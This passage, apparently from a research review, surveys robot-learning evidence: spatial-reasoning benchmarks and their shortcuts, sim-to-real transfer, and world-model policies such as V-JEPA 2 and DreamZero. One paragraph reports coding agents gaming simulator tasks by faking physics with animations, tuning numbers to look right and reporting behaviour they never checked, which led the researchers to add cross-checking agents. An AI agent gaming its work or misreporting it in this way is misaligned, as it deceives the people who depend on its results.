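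SSR, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 73.9 on VSI-Bench. InternVL3.5, which is about 34 times as large, scored 69.5, and Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters scored 62.7. A simpler version of SSR that uses only ordinary images scored 71.9.

SSR owes much of this lead to specialised data, and comparing it with larger models cannot show how much comes from the maps. SSR trained on about 5.6 million examples in its first stage and 917,000 in its second, while the structured dataset that Huawei built contained only about 190,000. Skipping the first stage lowered the simpler version's score by 3.1 points. The extra information about shape added 2.0 points when the model received each frame's information next to the matching image, but only 0.2 when it came in one block after all the images.

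SSR's total also makes it look closer to human performance than it is, because SSR beats people on the three types of question that require estimates in units, averaging 74 to their 51. On the other five types, SSR again averages 74, but people average 96. SSR, a small specialised model, does worst on routes, scoring 48.5, while GPT-5, a general model, scores 50.2 and people score 95.8. Route questions are also the only type that the benchmark's designers could not generate by rule, which makes practice questions harder to mass-produce.

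### Answering without looking

Some questions in these tests have predictable answers. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is two. Dishwashers average 90 centimetres on their longest side and hardly vary, so a model that has learned this can answer questions about their size without using the video.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model could gain on VSI-Bench by training on its questions and answers, without any video. They divided the benchmark into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test. The model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. The same procedure made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of university subjects, so the weakness comes from the way VSI-Bench generates its questions.

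A simpler program did even better on object sizes by mostly predicting the typical size for each kind of object. It scored 61.4, while people who had watched the video scored 60.4. The program had an unfair advantage because it learned the typical sizes from other answers in the test. But a model that trains on millions of similar questions about similar rooms can learn much the same thing. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it.

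MindCube has the same problem. One model trained on its questions scored 51.7 with the photographs and 50.7 without them. SenseNova-SI's score fell from 85.6 to 52.5 when Cai and colleagues removed the photographs, so it was using them, but 52.5 is still well above the 33 expected from guessing.

Brown and colleagues then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to guess. Scores fell, but the ranking barely changed:

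| Model | Original VSI-Bench | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| SSR | 73.9 | 69.9 |
| SenseNova-SI | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| Cambrian-S, another specialised model | 67.5 | 56.3 |
| InternVL3, before SenseTime's training | 42.1 | 38.5 |

Only one of the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested themselves moved up the ranking, from fifth to third. SenseTime's training added 26.6 points on the original test and 24.3 on the reduced one. Shortcuts therefore explain little of the specialised models' lead, though they partly explain why all the models score as high as they do.

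Cai and colleagues also trained InternVL3 on 800,000 of their examples with the images removed. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 8.1 points, compared with 18.8 when the images were included. On the reduced version of VSI-Bench, the gains were 3.9 and 15.3 points, so removing questions had weakened the shortcuts without eliminating them. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions are hand-written, training without images raised the score by only 0.2 points, compared with 8.4 with images. Claims about spatial reasoning should rest mainly on hand-written questions, although these take longer to produce.

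### From a right answer to a finished task

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's scores on spatial questions predict whether a robot goes for the right object. They built a VLA on the vision-language model Qwen3.5 and had it control a simulated household robot in 14 tasks that depended on spatial instructions, such as reaching for the second tool from the left. They also tested Qwen3.5 on questions about the same scenes. The robot tended to go for the right object more often in tasks where Qwen3.5 answered more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.61 for versions of the robot that received extra visual cues.

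The measured correlation of 0.71 comes from only 14 tasks, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. It also concerns choosing the right object, and the robot often chose correctly but then failed to finish the task. In ten navigation tasks, the robot's success correlated only weakly with its model's answers about direction.

Another of their experiments is more useful because it shows how much a perfect spatial answer would improve performance. The team trained a version of the robot with the correct target marked in its camera image, which removed the spatial question. Full-task success in new scenes rose from 27.9% to 44.8%. Spatial understanding was therefore an obstacle, but the robot still failed more than half the time with the target marked. When the team kept a familiar scene and changed only the instruction, the unaided robot committed to the wrong object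 in 70% of trials, much like the policies that memorised scenes in LIBERO.

*Spa-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem with real robots. Three VLAs controlling a cheap robot arm succeeded in 68% to 73% of trials when objects were in familiar arrangements, but in only 41% to 52% when the arrangements were new. Replacing a spatial description with a direct instruction raised success by 28 to 40 percentage points. The VLAs could often make the arm perform the movement but failed to identify which object the instruction meant.

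These studies compare tasks or instructions. A buyer would want to know whether the model with the higher score makes the better robot, and here the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues had five models write programs to control their simulated robot:

| Model | Questions about one image | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5% | 51.4% |
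| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 50.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 46.8% | 5.1% |

The scores separate the three large models from the two small ones, but Claude had the highest success rate despite giving the worst answers of the large models. Writing a good program takes more than spatial understanding, and all five models could use the same object-recognition tools, so their own visual perception mattered less than it would under direct control.

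Cai and colleagues found a larger mismatch when they used models to control a simulated arm without further training. Training InternVL3 on SenseTime's data raised its success rate from 10.4% to 16.6%, or from 20.8% to 33.3% with more helpful prompts. This suggests that practice with questions can help a robot, but the test may have been small. The percentages fit 48 tasks, in which case the first gain was from five successes to eight. GPT-4o, an older general model, succeeded 37.5% of the time, or 45.8% with the more helpful prompts. Yet its VSI-Bench score is 34.0, according to *SpatialSpeak*, about half of SenseNova-SI's.

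A model can even control robots well and be unable to answer questions. Chen and colleagues extracted the vision-language part of π0.5, one of the strongest VLAs, and tested it on their spatial questions. It scored 0.9%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so it had evidently lost the ability to answer in the required form. Any spatial knowledge π0.5 has can therefore be observed only through the movements it produces.

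*Seeing Across Views* (2025) also reports that models with better spatial scores do better on robotic tasks, mainly among the stronger models. But the benchmark tests both skills with questions. A model that is good at one kind of question about a robot will often be good at another, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well a model can control a robot's movement.

### Trends that would favour one method

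The strongest evidence for general scaling would be new general-purpose models improving on every kind of spatial test at once, including tests with no public training data. MMSI-Bench is a good place to look because the best model in Cai and colleagues' comparison scored 45.2, while people score 97.2. If models from several companies passed 80 within a year or so, specialised data would seem unnecessary for answering spatial questions. If their scores rose quickly on VSI-Bench but stayed near 50 on hand-written questions, practice on similar questions would better explain the gains.

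The case for specialised data would look stronger if its gains on unfamiliar tests stopped flattening. At the latest rate of improvement, training on ten times as much of SenseTime's data would raise the model's MMSI-Bench score from 43 to about 48. A score above 60 would mean that more varied examples had taught the model something general. The gain should also appear with more than one starting model, because the improvements on BLINK and 3DSR appeared with only one.

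Showing that a new kind of model is better requires a matched comparison. Huawei could train two copies of SSR on the same scenes for the same time, one on maps and the other on ordinary questions made from the same measurements. Such controls are practical. *S-Mind* (2026), for example, includes models trained on the same reasoning examples as its own but without its special spatial tokens. If the map-trained copy of SSR led by ten points on routes and hand-written questions, that would be good evidence for structured scenes. It would only partly support the new-architecture forecast, because SSR learns where things are, while most versions of that forecast are about predicting what will happen to them.

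Any of these trends would matter more to robotics if better answers led to better movements. Researchers could test this with Chen and colleagues' set-up by swapping the robot's vision-language model for a series of models that differ only in their spatial training, while keeping the robot data the same. If a model that scored 20 points higher on spatial questions also finished many more tasks, developers could use the questions to choose between training methods before building a robot. If the robot's success rate hardly changed, even a perfect score on VSI-Bench would be weak evidence for any of the four forecasts.

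## Skills learned in simulation and tried on real robots

Simulators make robot practice almost as easy to run as spatial questions, but the simulation forecast depends on whether that practice carries over to real robots. By late 2026, robots that had learned a task only in simulation could put objects away, fold T-shirts and push pegs into very tight holes. Someone relying on Goldberg's argument about friction would not have expected all of this. But most of the tasks were short, and some of the robots had help they would not get in a home.

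### From a virtual scene to a real machine

An engineer first has to build the scene, which according to *SR-Platform* (2026) means finding or drawing three-dimensional objects, converting them to a format the simulator accepts, placing them within the robot's reach without overlap, and adding the robot. The objects also need physical properties such as mass and friction.

The simulator then moves time forward in tiny steps. At each step it works out which surfaces are touching, calculates the forces between them and updates every position. This is manageable for a foot on a floor, but a shirt can bend anywhere and touch itself in several layers, so small errors in the forces can soon produce a different fold.

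Nobody can measure every property of a real robot and its surroundings exactly, so developers vary these properties at random in simulation, which is called domain randomisation. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot arm that learned to put pegs in holes. For each attempt, the simulator chose new values for friction and for the stiffness of the arm's controller. It also gave the robot a slightly wrong position for the hole, added noise to the sensors, and scaled the force readings or set them to zero. A policy that works across all these variations has a good chance of working on the real robot too, if the real values lie within the range it trained on.

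Ma and colleagues trained their policy by trial and error rather than by copying demonstrations. Their simulator rewarded the policy for lining up the peg, and gave more reward for moving the peg down when it was well aligned. A second network, which received the true friction and positions, estimated how well each attempt was going. The policy received only information a real robot would have.

Finally, the developers switch off the randomisation and run the policy on the real machine. Small differences between the simulated and real sensors can still make it fail. In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained robots to handle cloth and plastic bags, and the policies failed completely at all five tasks unless the training images imitated the real cameras' colour errors.

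### Why walking came first

Walking is well suited to training in simulation. The manufacturer knows the mass and length of every part of the robot, the main contact is between feet and floor, and a robot can often correct a slightly misplaced step with the next one. A basic walking controller also doesn't need cameras, so the simulation doesn't have to look real.

Figure trained the whole-body controller in Helix 02 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. Even at real-time speed, these would produce almost 23 years of experience in an hour. The controller is a network with 10 million parameters that receives the robot's joint positions and body motion, but no images, and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code and worked on real robots without further training. In Figure's main demonstration, a robot spent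 four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, carrying dishes as it walked around a kitchen.

Helix 02's controller learned in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement without falling over, so its skill comes partly from human data. A separate network, which uses cameras and touch sensors, controls how the robot handles the dishes. Helix 02 is therefore strong evidence that balance transfers from simulation, but it provides little evidence about grasping.

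In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 simulated demonstrations to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk to a table, pick up a banana and put it in a basket. In 20 real trials, the robot reached the table every time, picked up the banana 10 times and finished the task 7 times. With 800 demonstrations, it picked up the banana 15 times and finished the task 12 times.

Simulation training had an early success in handling objects. 机器之心 reports that in 2018 OpenAI's Dactyl project used simulation to teach a robot hand to turn objects, and that the hand later manipulated a Rubik's cube. But OpenAI closed its robotics team a few years later, partly because robot data were scarce.

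### Rigid objects and tight fits

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, makes the broadest case for training robots in simulation to handle objects. Ai2 generated 1.7 million demonstrations in virtual houses, using programs that planned each movement, and varied the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions. The resulting policy, MolmoBot, trained on no real robot data but succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data.

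The team attributes the gap to data, but its results suggest that the model mattered too. A second policy, trained on the simulated demonstrations but with π0's architecture, succeeded in only 46.5% of trials. Its lead over π0.5 is small enough to be chance, but it clearly beat the original π0, which has the same architecture and learned from real data. That comparison favours simulation, although the simulated demonstrations also focused on the kinds of task in the test.

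MolmoBot's real-world picking improved with more simulated demonstrations, but hardly at all with more virtual houses. Variety had less effect here than in Lin and colleagues' experiments with real demonstrations. MolmoBot's developers suggest that its vision model needed little extra visual variety because it was already trained on ordinary images. If so, that general training helped the simulated data transfer to real robots.

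MolmoBot did worse when it had to pull doors open. A version trained for this task opened 77.7% of doors in simulation but succeeded in only two of nine real trials, some of which had hardware faults.

Policies trained in simulation have also handled tight fits, which were expected to be even harder. Ma and colleagues tested their peg policies on real holes with a clearance of 0.02 millimetres, less than the width of a human hair. With force sensors in the fingertips, the robot succeeded in 75 of 80 trials across four peg shapes, compared with 45 for policies without force readings. Another policy, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded 95% of the time on eight real insertion tasks it had never practised.

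This result is surprising given the insertion experiments by Xu, Xu and colleagues, where the need for demonstrations rose sharply as the clearance approached about two millimetres. Ma and colleagues used no demonstrations, and their simulator supplied the force readings that ordinary video lacks. Brooks is right that touch matters, but three numbers describing the force at the fingertips seem to be enough for this task.

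However, the robot started each insertion with the peg already in its gripper, and a person had guided the arm by hand to record where the hole was. *Play2Perfect* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the robot also had to pick up the part and turn it the right way. It succeeded in all ten trials with 10 millimetres of clearance, nine of ten with 2 millimetres and six of ten with 0.5 millimetres. Most failures came during the final contact, when the hand could block the camera's view and real forces could differ from simulated ones.

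### Cloth and liquids

Common simulators have trouble with cloth because a gripper squeezes several thin layers into almost no space. Hu and colleagues found that cloth in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim became unstable and the gripper failed to pick up a garment. In another simulator, the robot passed through the fabric. They built a more reliable simulator and used stiffness and friction values measured on real fabrics. Their policies, trained on 200 simulated demonstrations per task, succeeded in 91% of real trials on average, including tasks with plastic bags.

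In *FoldNet++*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report success rates above 90% at folding real T-shirts in unfamiliar places, after training only on synthetic data. Their dataset contains 120,000 demonstrations with 1,000 different shirts. Fewer demonstrations may not be enough. In *FabricBench* (2026), policies learned each task from 200 demonstrations, and none folded a T-shirt more than 36% of the time, even in the simulator. They rarely recovered once a fold had gone wrong.

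The simulated physics can also be wrong. *Instant-Fold* (2026) describes real garments whose edges stuck out stiffly instead of hanging down as predicted, and others that slid across a slippery table. These are the kinds of errors Goldberg warned about, although the same robots also failed because of camera problems and slipping grippers.

There is less evidence for skills that involve liquids. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists liquids among the things still difficult to simulate accurately, and the robot in its pouring task poured a ping-pong ball instead of a liquid. The paper suggests that learned video simulators might help.

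### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Developers can combine real and simulated data. Maddukuri and colleagues, who include both Fan and Goldberg, trained policies for six tasks on 20 to 50 real demonstrations each, then trained the same kind of policy on those demonstrations plus thousands of simulated ones. Average success in the real world rose from 45.3% to 83.2%. Success at one task, closing a cabinet door, rose from 10% to 100%. The average for the other five tasks rose from 52% to 80%.

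The simulated scenes did not have to be exact copies of the real ones. The average was 76.8% with simulated data made for other purposes, and 81.1% with scenes that resembled the real tasks but contained different objects of the same kinds.

In a test where a humanoid moved a cup, the best mixture drew 99% of training examples from simulation. At 99.5% and above, success fell from 95% to as low as 60%. But the test used 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 20 real ones, so simply combining the datasets would have made the mixture 98% simulated. The right percentage depends on the sizes of the datasets. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) recommends searching between the smaller dataset's share of all demonstrations and the square root of the ratio of the smaller dataset's size to the larger's. For 20 and 1,000 demonstrations, that means 2%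 to 14% real data, a range that starts slightly above the 1% that worked best for the cup.

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied a single task, pushing a T-shaped block into position. With 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised the number of successes from 2 to 14 out of 20 trials. With 50 real demonstrations, it rose from 10 to 19. With 150, the robot succeeded every time without simulated demonstrations.

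To estimate what each kind of data was worth, they used a second simulator in place of the real world, which allowed many more tests. The error in predicted movements followed this formula:

error ∝ S^(−0.285) × R^(−0.587)

S is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator, and R is the number from the "real" one. Doubling R reduces the error about as much as quadrupling S. The effect of adding one demonstration depends on how many there already are. With 50 "real" demonstrations and 2,000 simulated ones, adding one "real" demonstration reduces the error as much as adding roughly 80 simulated ones, because a 2% increase in R has the same effect as about a 4% increase in S. Success rates also levelled off as S grew, and raising them further took more "real" data.

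In this pushing task, success was 15.5% higher when both simulators used the same physics. Making only the images identical slightly reduced success, apparently because the policy could no longer distinguish between the simulators and choose the movements that would work in each.

Yang and colleagues' results were more favourable to simulation. Across three tasks, their humanoid succeeded about as often after 100 simulated demonstrations per task (43.3%) as after 100 real ones (46.7%). With 800 simulated demonstrations, it succeeded 66.7% of the time. Adding the 100 real ones to those 800 gave 53.3%, though with 60 trials per policy the drop could be chance.

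The simulated images may have been the problem here. Reaching for a banana depends heavily on seeing it correctly, whereas pushing a block depends more on friction. In a small test, a policy trained on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations moved the banana successfully in 6 of 10 trials. The team then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with photographs. A policy trained on this new mixture, with the same movements, succeeded in all 10 trials.

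Simulation also let the team cover more situations. When the starting positions and objects changed, a policy trained on simulated demonstrations of those changes succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations that did not include them.

The robot's skills came only partly from simulation. It started with a pretrained VLA, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and people had steered the simulated robot through 15 demonstrations of each task for the software to adapt. Using eight graphics processors, the simulator produced successful demonstrations only 1.8 times as fast as a person with a real robot. Its main advantage was that it could run without a person.

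### GEN-1.5's simulated demonstrations

Generalist pretrained GEN-1.5 without simulated images or movements. When the company put a demonstration recorded in a simulator into the model's short-term memory, a real robot still carried out the task. The robot could also do this with a different hand and with objects of other sizes in new positions. The demonstration could come from a program or from a person steering a simulated robot. Generalist has not published a success rate for these simulated demonstrations.

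This result mainly supports the robot-data forecast, if recordings of people count as physical data. The model learned what to do in simulation, but its ability to grip a real object must have come from pretraining. The result also fits Levine's view that simulators become more useful once a model has real experience. Supporters of simulation can reasonably point out that developers could stop recording real demonstrations for some new tasks. That would save money, but simulated practice would still have a much smaller role than it does in the simulation forecast.

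A general-purpose model can use simulated experience in a similar way. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the images and movements from a successful simulated attempt to press a lift button. Astra then took less time to press a button with a real robot than it did without that record. Each condition had only three trials, so it is uncertain how much time the record saves.

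Generalist could repeat its ten-task test with simulated demonstrations. If the success rate stayed near the 59% it reached with physical demonstrations, even on tasks such as opening jars, the simulated ones would be a good substitute. If the rate dropped mainly on tasks that need careful force, the simulated demonstrations would be missing something about contact.

### Simulators written by AI models

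AI models could make simulation much cheaper by building the simulations themselves. *BWM-Forge* (2026) describes several earlier tools of this kind, including GenSim and RoboGen, which generate tasks and scenes, and Eureka, which writes the rewards a robot learns from. Yang and colleagues gave an AI agent smartphone images of a room, and it built a working simulated copy with seven objects in 7 hours and 13 minutes, for $22.82. Astra's copies of real scenes can also include physical parameters, according to 机器之心.

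In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had coding agents write 25 simulators of physical work, including welding, laundry folding and wine pouring. In the wine simulator, trapped air makes the bottle glug, and the bottle empties at a rate measured on a real bottle. If this quality is typical, liquids and cloth may soon be much less of an obstacle to training robots in simulation.

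The agents also cheated. Some replaced missing physics with an animation, attached objects to each other so they would move together, or adjusted numbers until the result looked right. Others reported behaviour they had never checked. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore had four other agents inspect each simulator, rerun its experiments and try to break it, and the first agent had to fix the problems they found. They repeated this three times for each simulator.

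These inspections can reveal an object that passes through a wall, but not how slippery a particular kitchen drawer is. Somebody has to measure that, or a robot has to pull the drawer and compare the result with the simulation. The geometry can also be inaccurate. Yang and colleagues' virtual room differed from a laser scan by about 5.5 centimetres on a standard measure of distance between shapes, so they made separate scans of the objects to be handled.

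A robot learning in simulation also needs successful attempts to learn from. Yang and colleagues asked Astra to generate demonstrations of the banana task. Astra took five hours to produce 50 good ones, compared with 34 minutes for their own method. A robot trained on 100 of Astra's demonstrations finished that task in 4 of 20 trials and never finished a second task, putting a hat on a cabinet. For now, general-purpose models seem better at building simulated environments than at producing demonstrations in them.

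If these tools succeed, supporters of the simulation forecast and supporters of the general-model forecast could both cite that as evidence, as they could with the pen-spinning hand that Astra trained.

### Whether simulators pick the right policy

Testing policies in a simulator can also save money, if the policy that scores highest there is also the best on a real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares how five VLAs ranked in three simulators and in 1,115 real trials. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best, where 1 means an identical order. After a little extra training on data from the best simulator, the correlation rose to 0.875, but too much of this training can hide how well a policy copes with change.

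Five policies are too few for much confidence. If the order were random, a single comparison would still give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports a similar result for five other policies, using a different measure, Kendall's tau. Its value of 0.60 means the simulator put eight of the ten pairs of policies in the right order.

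Policies trained in a simulator may also have an unfair advantage when tested in one. In MolmoBot's simulated tests, the policy with π0's architecture scored 41.5% and π0.5 scored 10.0%. On real robots, they scored 46.5% and 39.2%. The simulated and real tests contained different tasks, but a developer who trusted the simulated scores would have greatly overestimated the first policy's lead on real robots.

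A simulator can also miss a serious weakness. *FetchMan* (2026) compares two ways of processing images in a humanoid that walks up to objects and grasps them. In simulation, the success rates were 67% and 42%. On the real robot, the full system succeeded 73.3% of the time with the better method, but never completed the whole task with the other.

### Three signposts for the simulation forecast

Developers should measure how many real demonstrations one simulated demonstration replaces. Yang and colleagues' rate was about one for one, while Wei and colleagues' formula gives about one eightieth in the example above. A better test would be to train the same model separately on 100, 400 and 1,600 demonstrations of each kind. The simulation forecast would gain strong support if 1,600 simulated demonstrations worked as well as at least 800 real ones and full-task success kept rising beyond 95%.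 If success levelled off with simulated data but kept rising with real data, that would support the robot-data forecast instead.

The test should then move to tasks with difficult contact, such as plugging in a charger, folding a towel and pouring water. The robot would have to find and pick up the objects itself. If a simulated demonstration were worth one real demonstration for moving a banana but only a fiftieth of one for inserting a plug, Goldberg's objection would still hold. If the rate stayed within a factor of two or three, there would be little reason to collect most real demonstrations.

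A convincing test of simulated rankings would include at least 20 policies, some trained in the simulator and others only on real recordings. Its organisers would publish the simulated ranking before the real trials began. A rank correlation above 0.9 between the simulated and real rankings, on contact tasks as well as easy ones, would let developers discard weak policies without testing them on a robot. As with RoboLab, accurate rankings would not show that the simulator is good for training policies.

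## Models that predict the physical world, compared at equal data

Engineers write the physics of an ordinary simulator by hand, whereas the new-architecture forecast requires a model that learns it. In some experiments, models that predict the future did better than policies that only copy movements, and in others they did worse. The best-controlled results suggest that prediction helps mainly when conditions change, and by too little to support the forecast.

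### The argument and its weak points

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a world-model company with $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). At a conference in July 2026, he explained why he considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

One premise is that predicting words or copying actions does not produce a usable model of physics. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the developers of a rival design argue that a VLA can learn how things move only from robot actions, because it starts from text and still images. A policy that copies actions can also ignore the scene, as the failures on LIBERO-PRO showed.

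Learning to act seems to teach a model some physics. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) compares two video predictors with the same architecture, and the one that also learned to produce actions better predicted the effects of a given action. Learning to predict does not guarantee good physics either. *What Matters* cites controlled studies in which generated videos broke the rules that solid objects obey, and scaling alone did not fix this.

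The other premise is that planning needs a model of physics. A robot that cannot predict that pulling a tablecloth will move the glass on it has no reason to avoid pulling. Levine replies that any mechanism for comparing outcomes is enough. Policies such as MolmoBot also put objects away without comparing outcomes. This objection is strong for short, familiar tasks but weaker for long, unfamiliar ones, where there may be no recorded movement that fits.

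The conclusion, that scaling present designs will stall, does not follow even if both premises are true. Developers can add prediction to an existing VLA by changing what its training rewards:

total error = action error + λ × prediction error

Here λ is the weight given to prediction. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) describes four ways of adding prediction to one small VLA. If one of them is enough, robot models need that addition but can keep the rest of their training method.

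### V-JEPA 2: predicting features and trying out actions

The best-documented robot test of LeCun's approach dates from June 2025, when he was still at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the model predict the features of those patches rather than their pixels. Features are lists of numbers that an encoder computes from each patch, and they can record where a ball is heading while leaving out the exact position of every blade of grass behind it.

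The team then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID, including failed attempts. This network takes the features of the current image, the gripper's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the features of the image a quarter of a second later.

To use the model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the goal. The software looks for the movements a that minimise this distance:

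distance = ‖P(a; z, s) − g‖

P is the prediction, z holds the features of the current image, s is the gripper's state and g holds the features of the goal photograph. The software samples 800 candidates at random, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot makes the first movement, takes another picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to DROID, with a cup and a box. They compared it with Octo, an older policy that copies demonstrations. Each percentage below combines 40 trials:

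| Skill | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 45% | 8% |
| Moving a held object | 75% | 43% |
| Picking up and placing | 73% | 13% |

V-JEPA 2 outperformed Octo with far less robot data. Octo was trained on more than a million robot demonstrations and then on all of DROID. However, V-JEPA 2 was also trained on a million hours of video, far more than Octo, so the comparison doesn't show whether its design or the video explains the better result.

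A person also did much of the planning for picking and placing, by supplying photographs of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final goal. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In the tests that the team timed, the software planned only one movement ahead and took 16 seconds to choose each movement.

A second comparison is relevant to LeCun's preference for predicting features rather than pixels. The team used Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to plan in the same way. Planning each movement with Cosmos took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates. Cosmos completed none of its 20 pick-and-place trials, while V-JEPA 2 completed 13 of 20 in the same laboratory.

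LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has not published a comparable robot result. Michael Rabbat, a vice-president there who worked on V-JEPA 2, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that some partners and suppliers of such companies don't know exactly what the companies are working on. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported predicting features but also showed that current models remain brittle.

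*RoboJEPA* (2026) scales the approach up to robot world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Their prediction error follows a regular curve as computing power grows. The developers fitted several curves to the smaller models and chose the one that best matched the two largest, so the curve was not quite a prediction made in advance. It also measures error in predicted features, which may indicate whether robots complete tasks even less directly than error in predicted movements does.

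### DreamZero and Dream-1: predicting video and actions together

World action models do without the search. DreamZero, which NVIDIA released in February 2026, starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Jim Fan was one of the project's leaders. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, split the problem into two parts:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | video, past)

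The model has to work out what a successful attempt would look like and then which movements would produce it, and one network learns both together. The generator can already do much of the first part, so the model needs robot data mainly to learn the movements.

DreamZero receives the instruction, the robot's joint positions and up to about six seconds of camera images. It generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and movements together, starting from random noise and removing it in several steps until the video and movements match. After the robot carries out the movements, the model replaces its predicted frames with the recorded ones, which stops errors in the video from building up.

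The first version took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, using two data-centre chips and a training method that tolerates unfinished video. This allows about seven predictions a second, which is fast enough for steady movement but well below the fifty or so of an ordinary robot controller, according to The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*. The Cosmos result from 2025 is therefore no longer good evidence that generating video is too slow for robots.

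DreamZero usually failed because the video it generated was wrong and the robot carried out what the video showed. This makes failures easier to diagnose, but The Decoder reports a safety concern that a confident wrong prediction can start a long chain of actions that is hard to stop.

Ye and colleagues also adapted DreamZero to another two-armed robot with only 30 minutes of data from 11 tasks. The robot could still follow instructions about objects that were not in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. Members of the team then founded Dream Labs, which released Dream-1 in October 2026. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a world action model that controls two-armed robots with simple grippers without training on any data from them. If that description is accurate, the model does something Levine said his company's models generally did not. Prices start at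 $3 an hour, less than Toropov paid for one trial with Astra.

Dream-1's videos show an 18-year-old PR2 research robot, 27 kinds of simulated robot, and chores such as folding a shirt and hanging up a mug. Dream Labs selected at least some of the clips, so they are better evidence of what Dream-1 can do than of how often it succeeds. A blind trial like RoboColosseum's, on robots that Dream Labs had not chosen, would be much more informative.

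### Experiments with the same robot data

Ye and colleagues also ran the most striking comparison with VLAs. They recorded about 500 hours of teleoperation in 22 places, including homes and supermarkets, with little repetition. They trained DreamZero and two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on these recordings, with the same number of steps and the same number of examples per step. They then tested the models in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. The scores include partial credit:

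| Model | Tasks in the recordings | Tasks absent from them |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA with earlier robot pretraining | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs without it | Near zero | Under 1% |

The unfamiliar tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces. With 80 trials for each average, the lead is too large to be chance. But full-task success was low. In a separate test on a Franka arm, DreamZero finished 9 of 40 attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 5 for GR00T and 3 for π0.5.

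DreamZero is much larger than the standard VLAs, so the team built bigger VLAs to compare it with. On easy pick-and-place tasks, with a shorter training run, DreamZero scored 21% with 5 billion parameters and 50% with 14 billion. VLAs of both sizes scored zero. At first sight, the VLAs' lack of improvement with size is the stall that the new-architecture forecast predicts.

The comparison does not control for pretraining. DreamZero started from a model trained on a vast amount of video, while the VLAs started from models trained on text and still images. DreamZero's lead could come from that video, from continuing to predict video during robot training, or from both. The large VLAs' score of exactly zero also suggests that their training recipe suited them badly, since smaller VLAs with more robot pretraining did learn from the same recordings.

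*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of prediction. Its September experiment is close to the one *What Matters* had proposed in June. The team, mainly at Samsung, trained versions of one model under matched settings, without starting from any existing policy. One version only copied actions, and others also learned to predict.

The version that only copied did best on 24 simulated humanoid tasks under familiar conditions. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the cameras, lighting, layouts and other features of LIBERO, learning to generate future video raised success from 77.96% to 81.22%, which is about 15% fewer failures. Most of the benefit came with changed camera angles, where success rose by 13 points. Success did not improve when the layout or the robot's starting position changed.

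Predicting the result of a given action is closer to LeCun's proposal than predicting what a successful attempt will look like, but it barely helped. It helped more when the team added it late in training, together with the reverse task of inferring which action led to a given result. Success then reached 83.15%. On real recordings from DROID, video generation lowered the squared error in predicted movements by 9%, but the team did not run these models on a robot.

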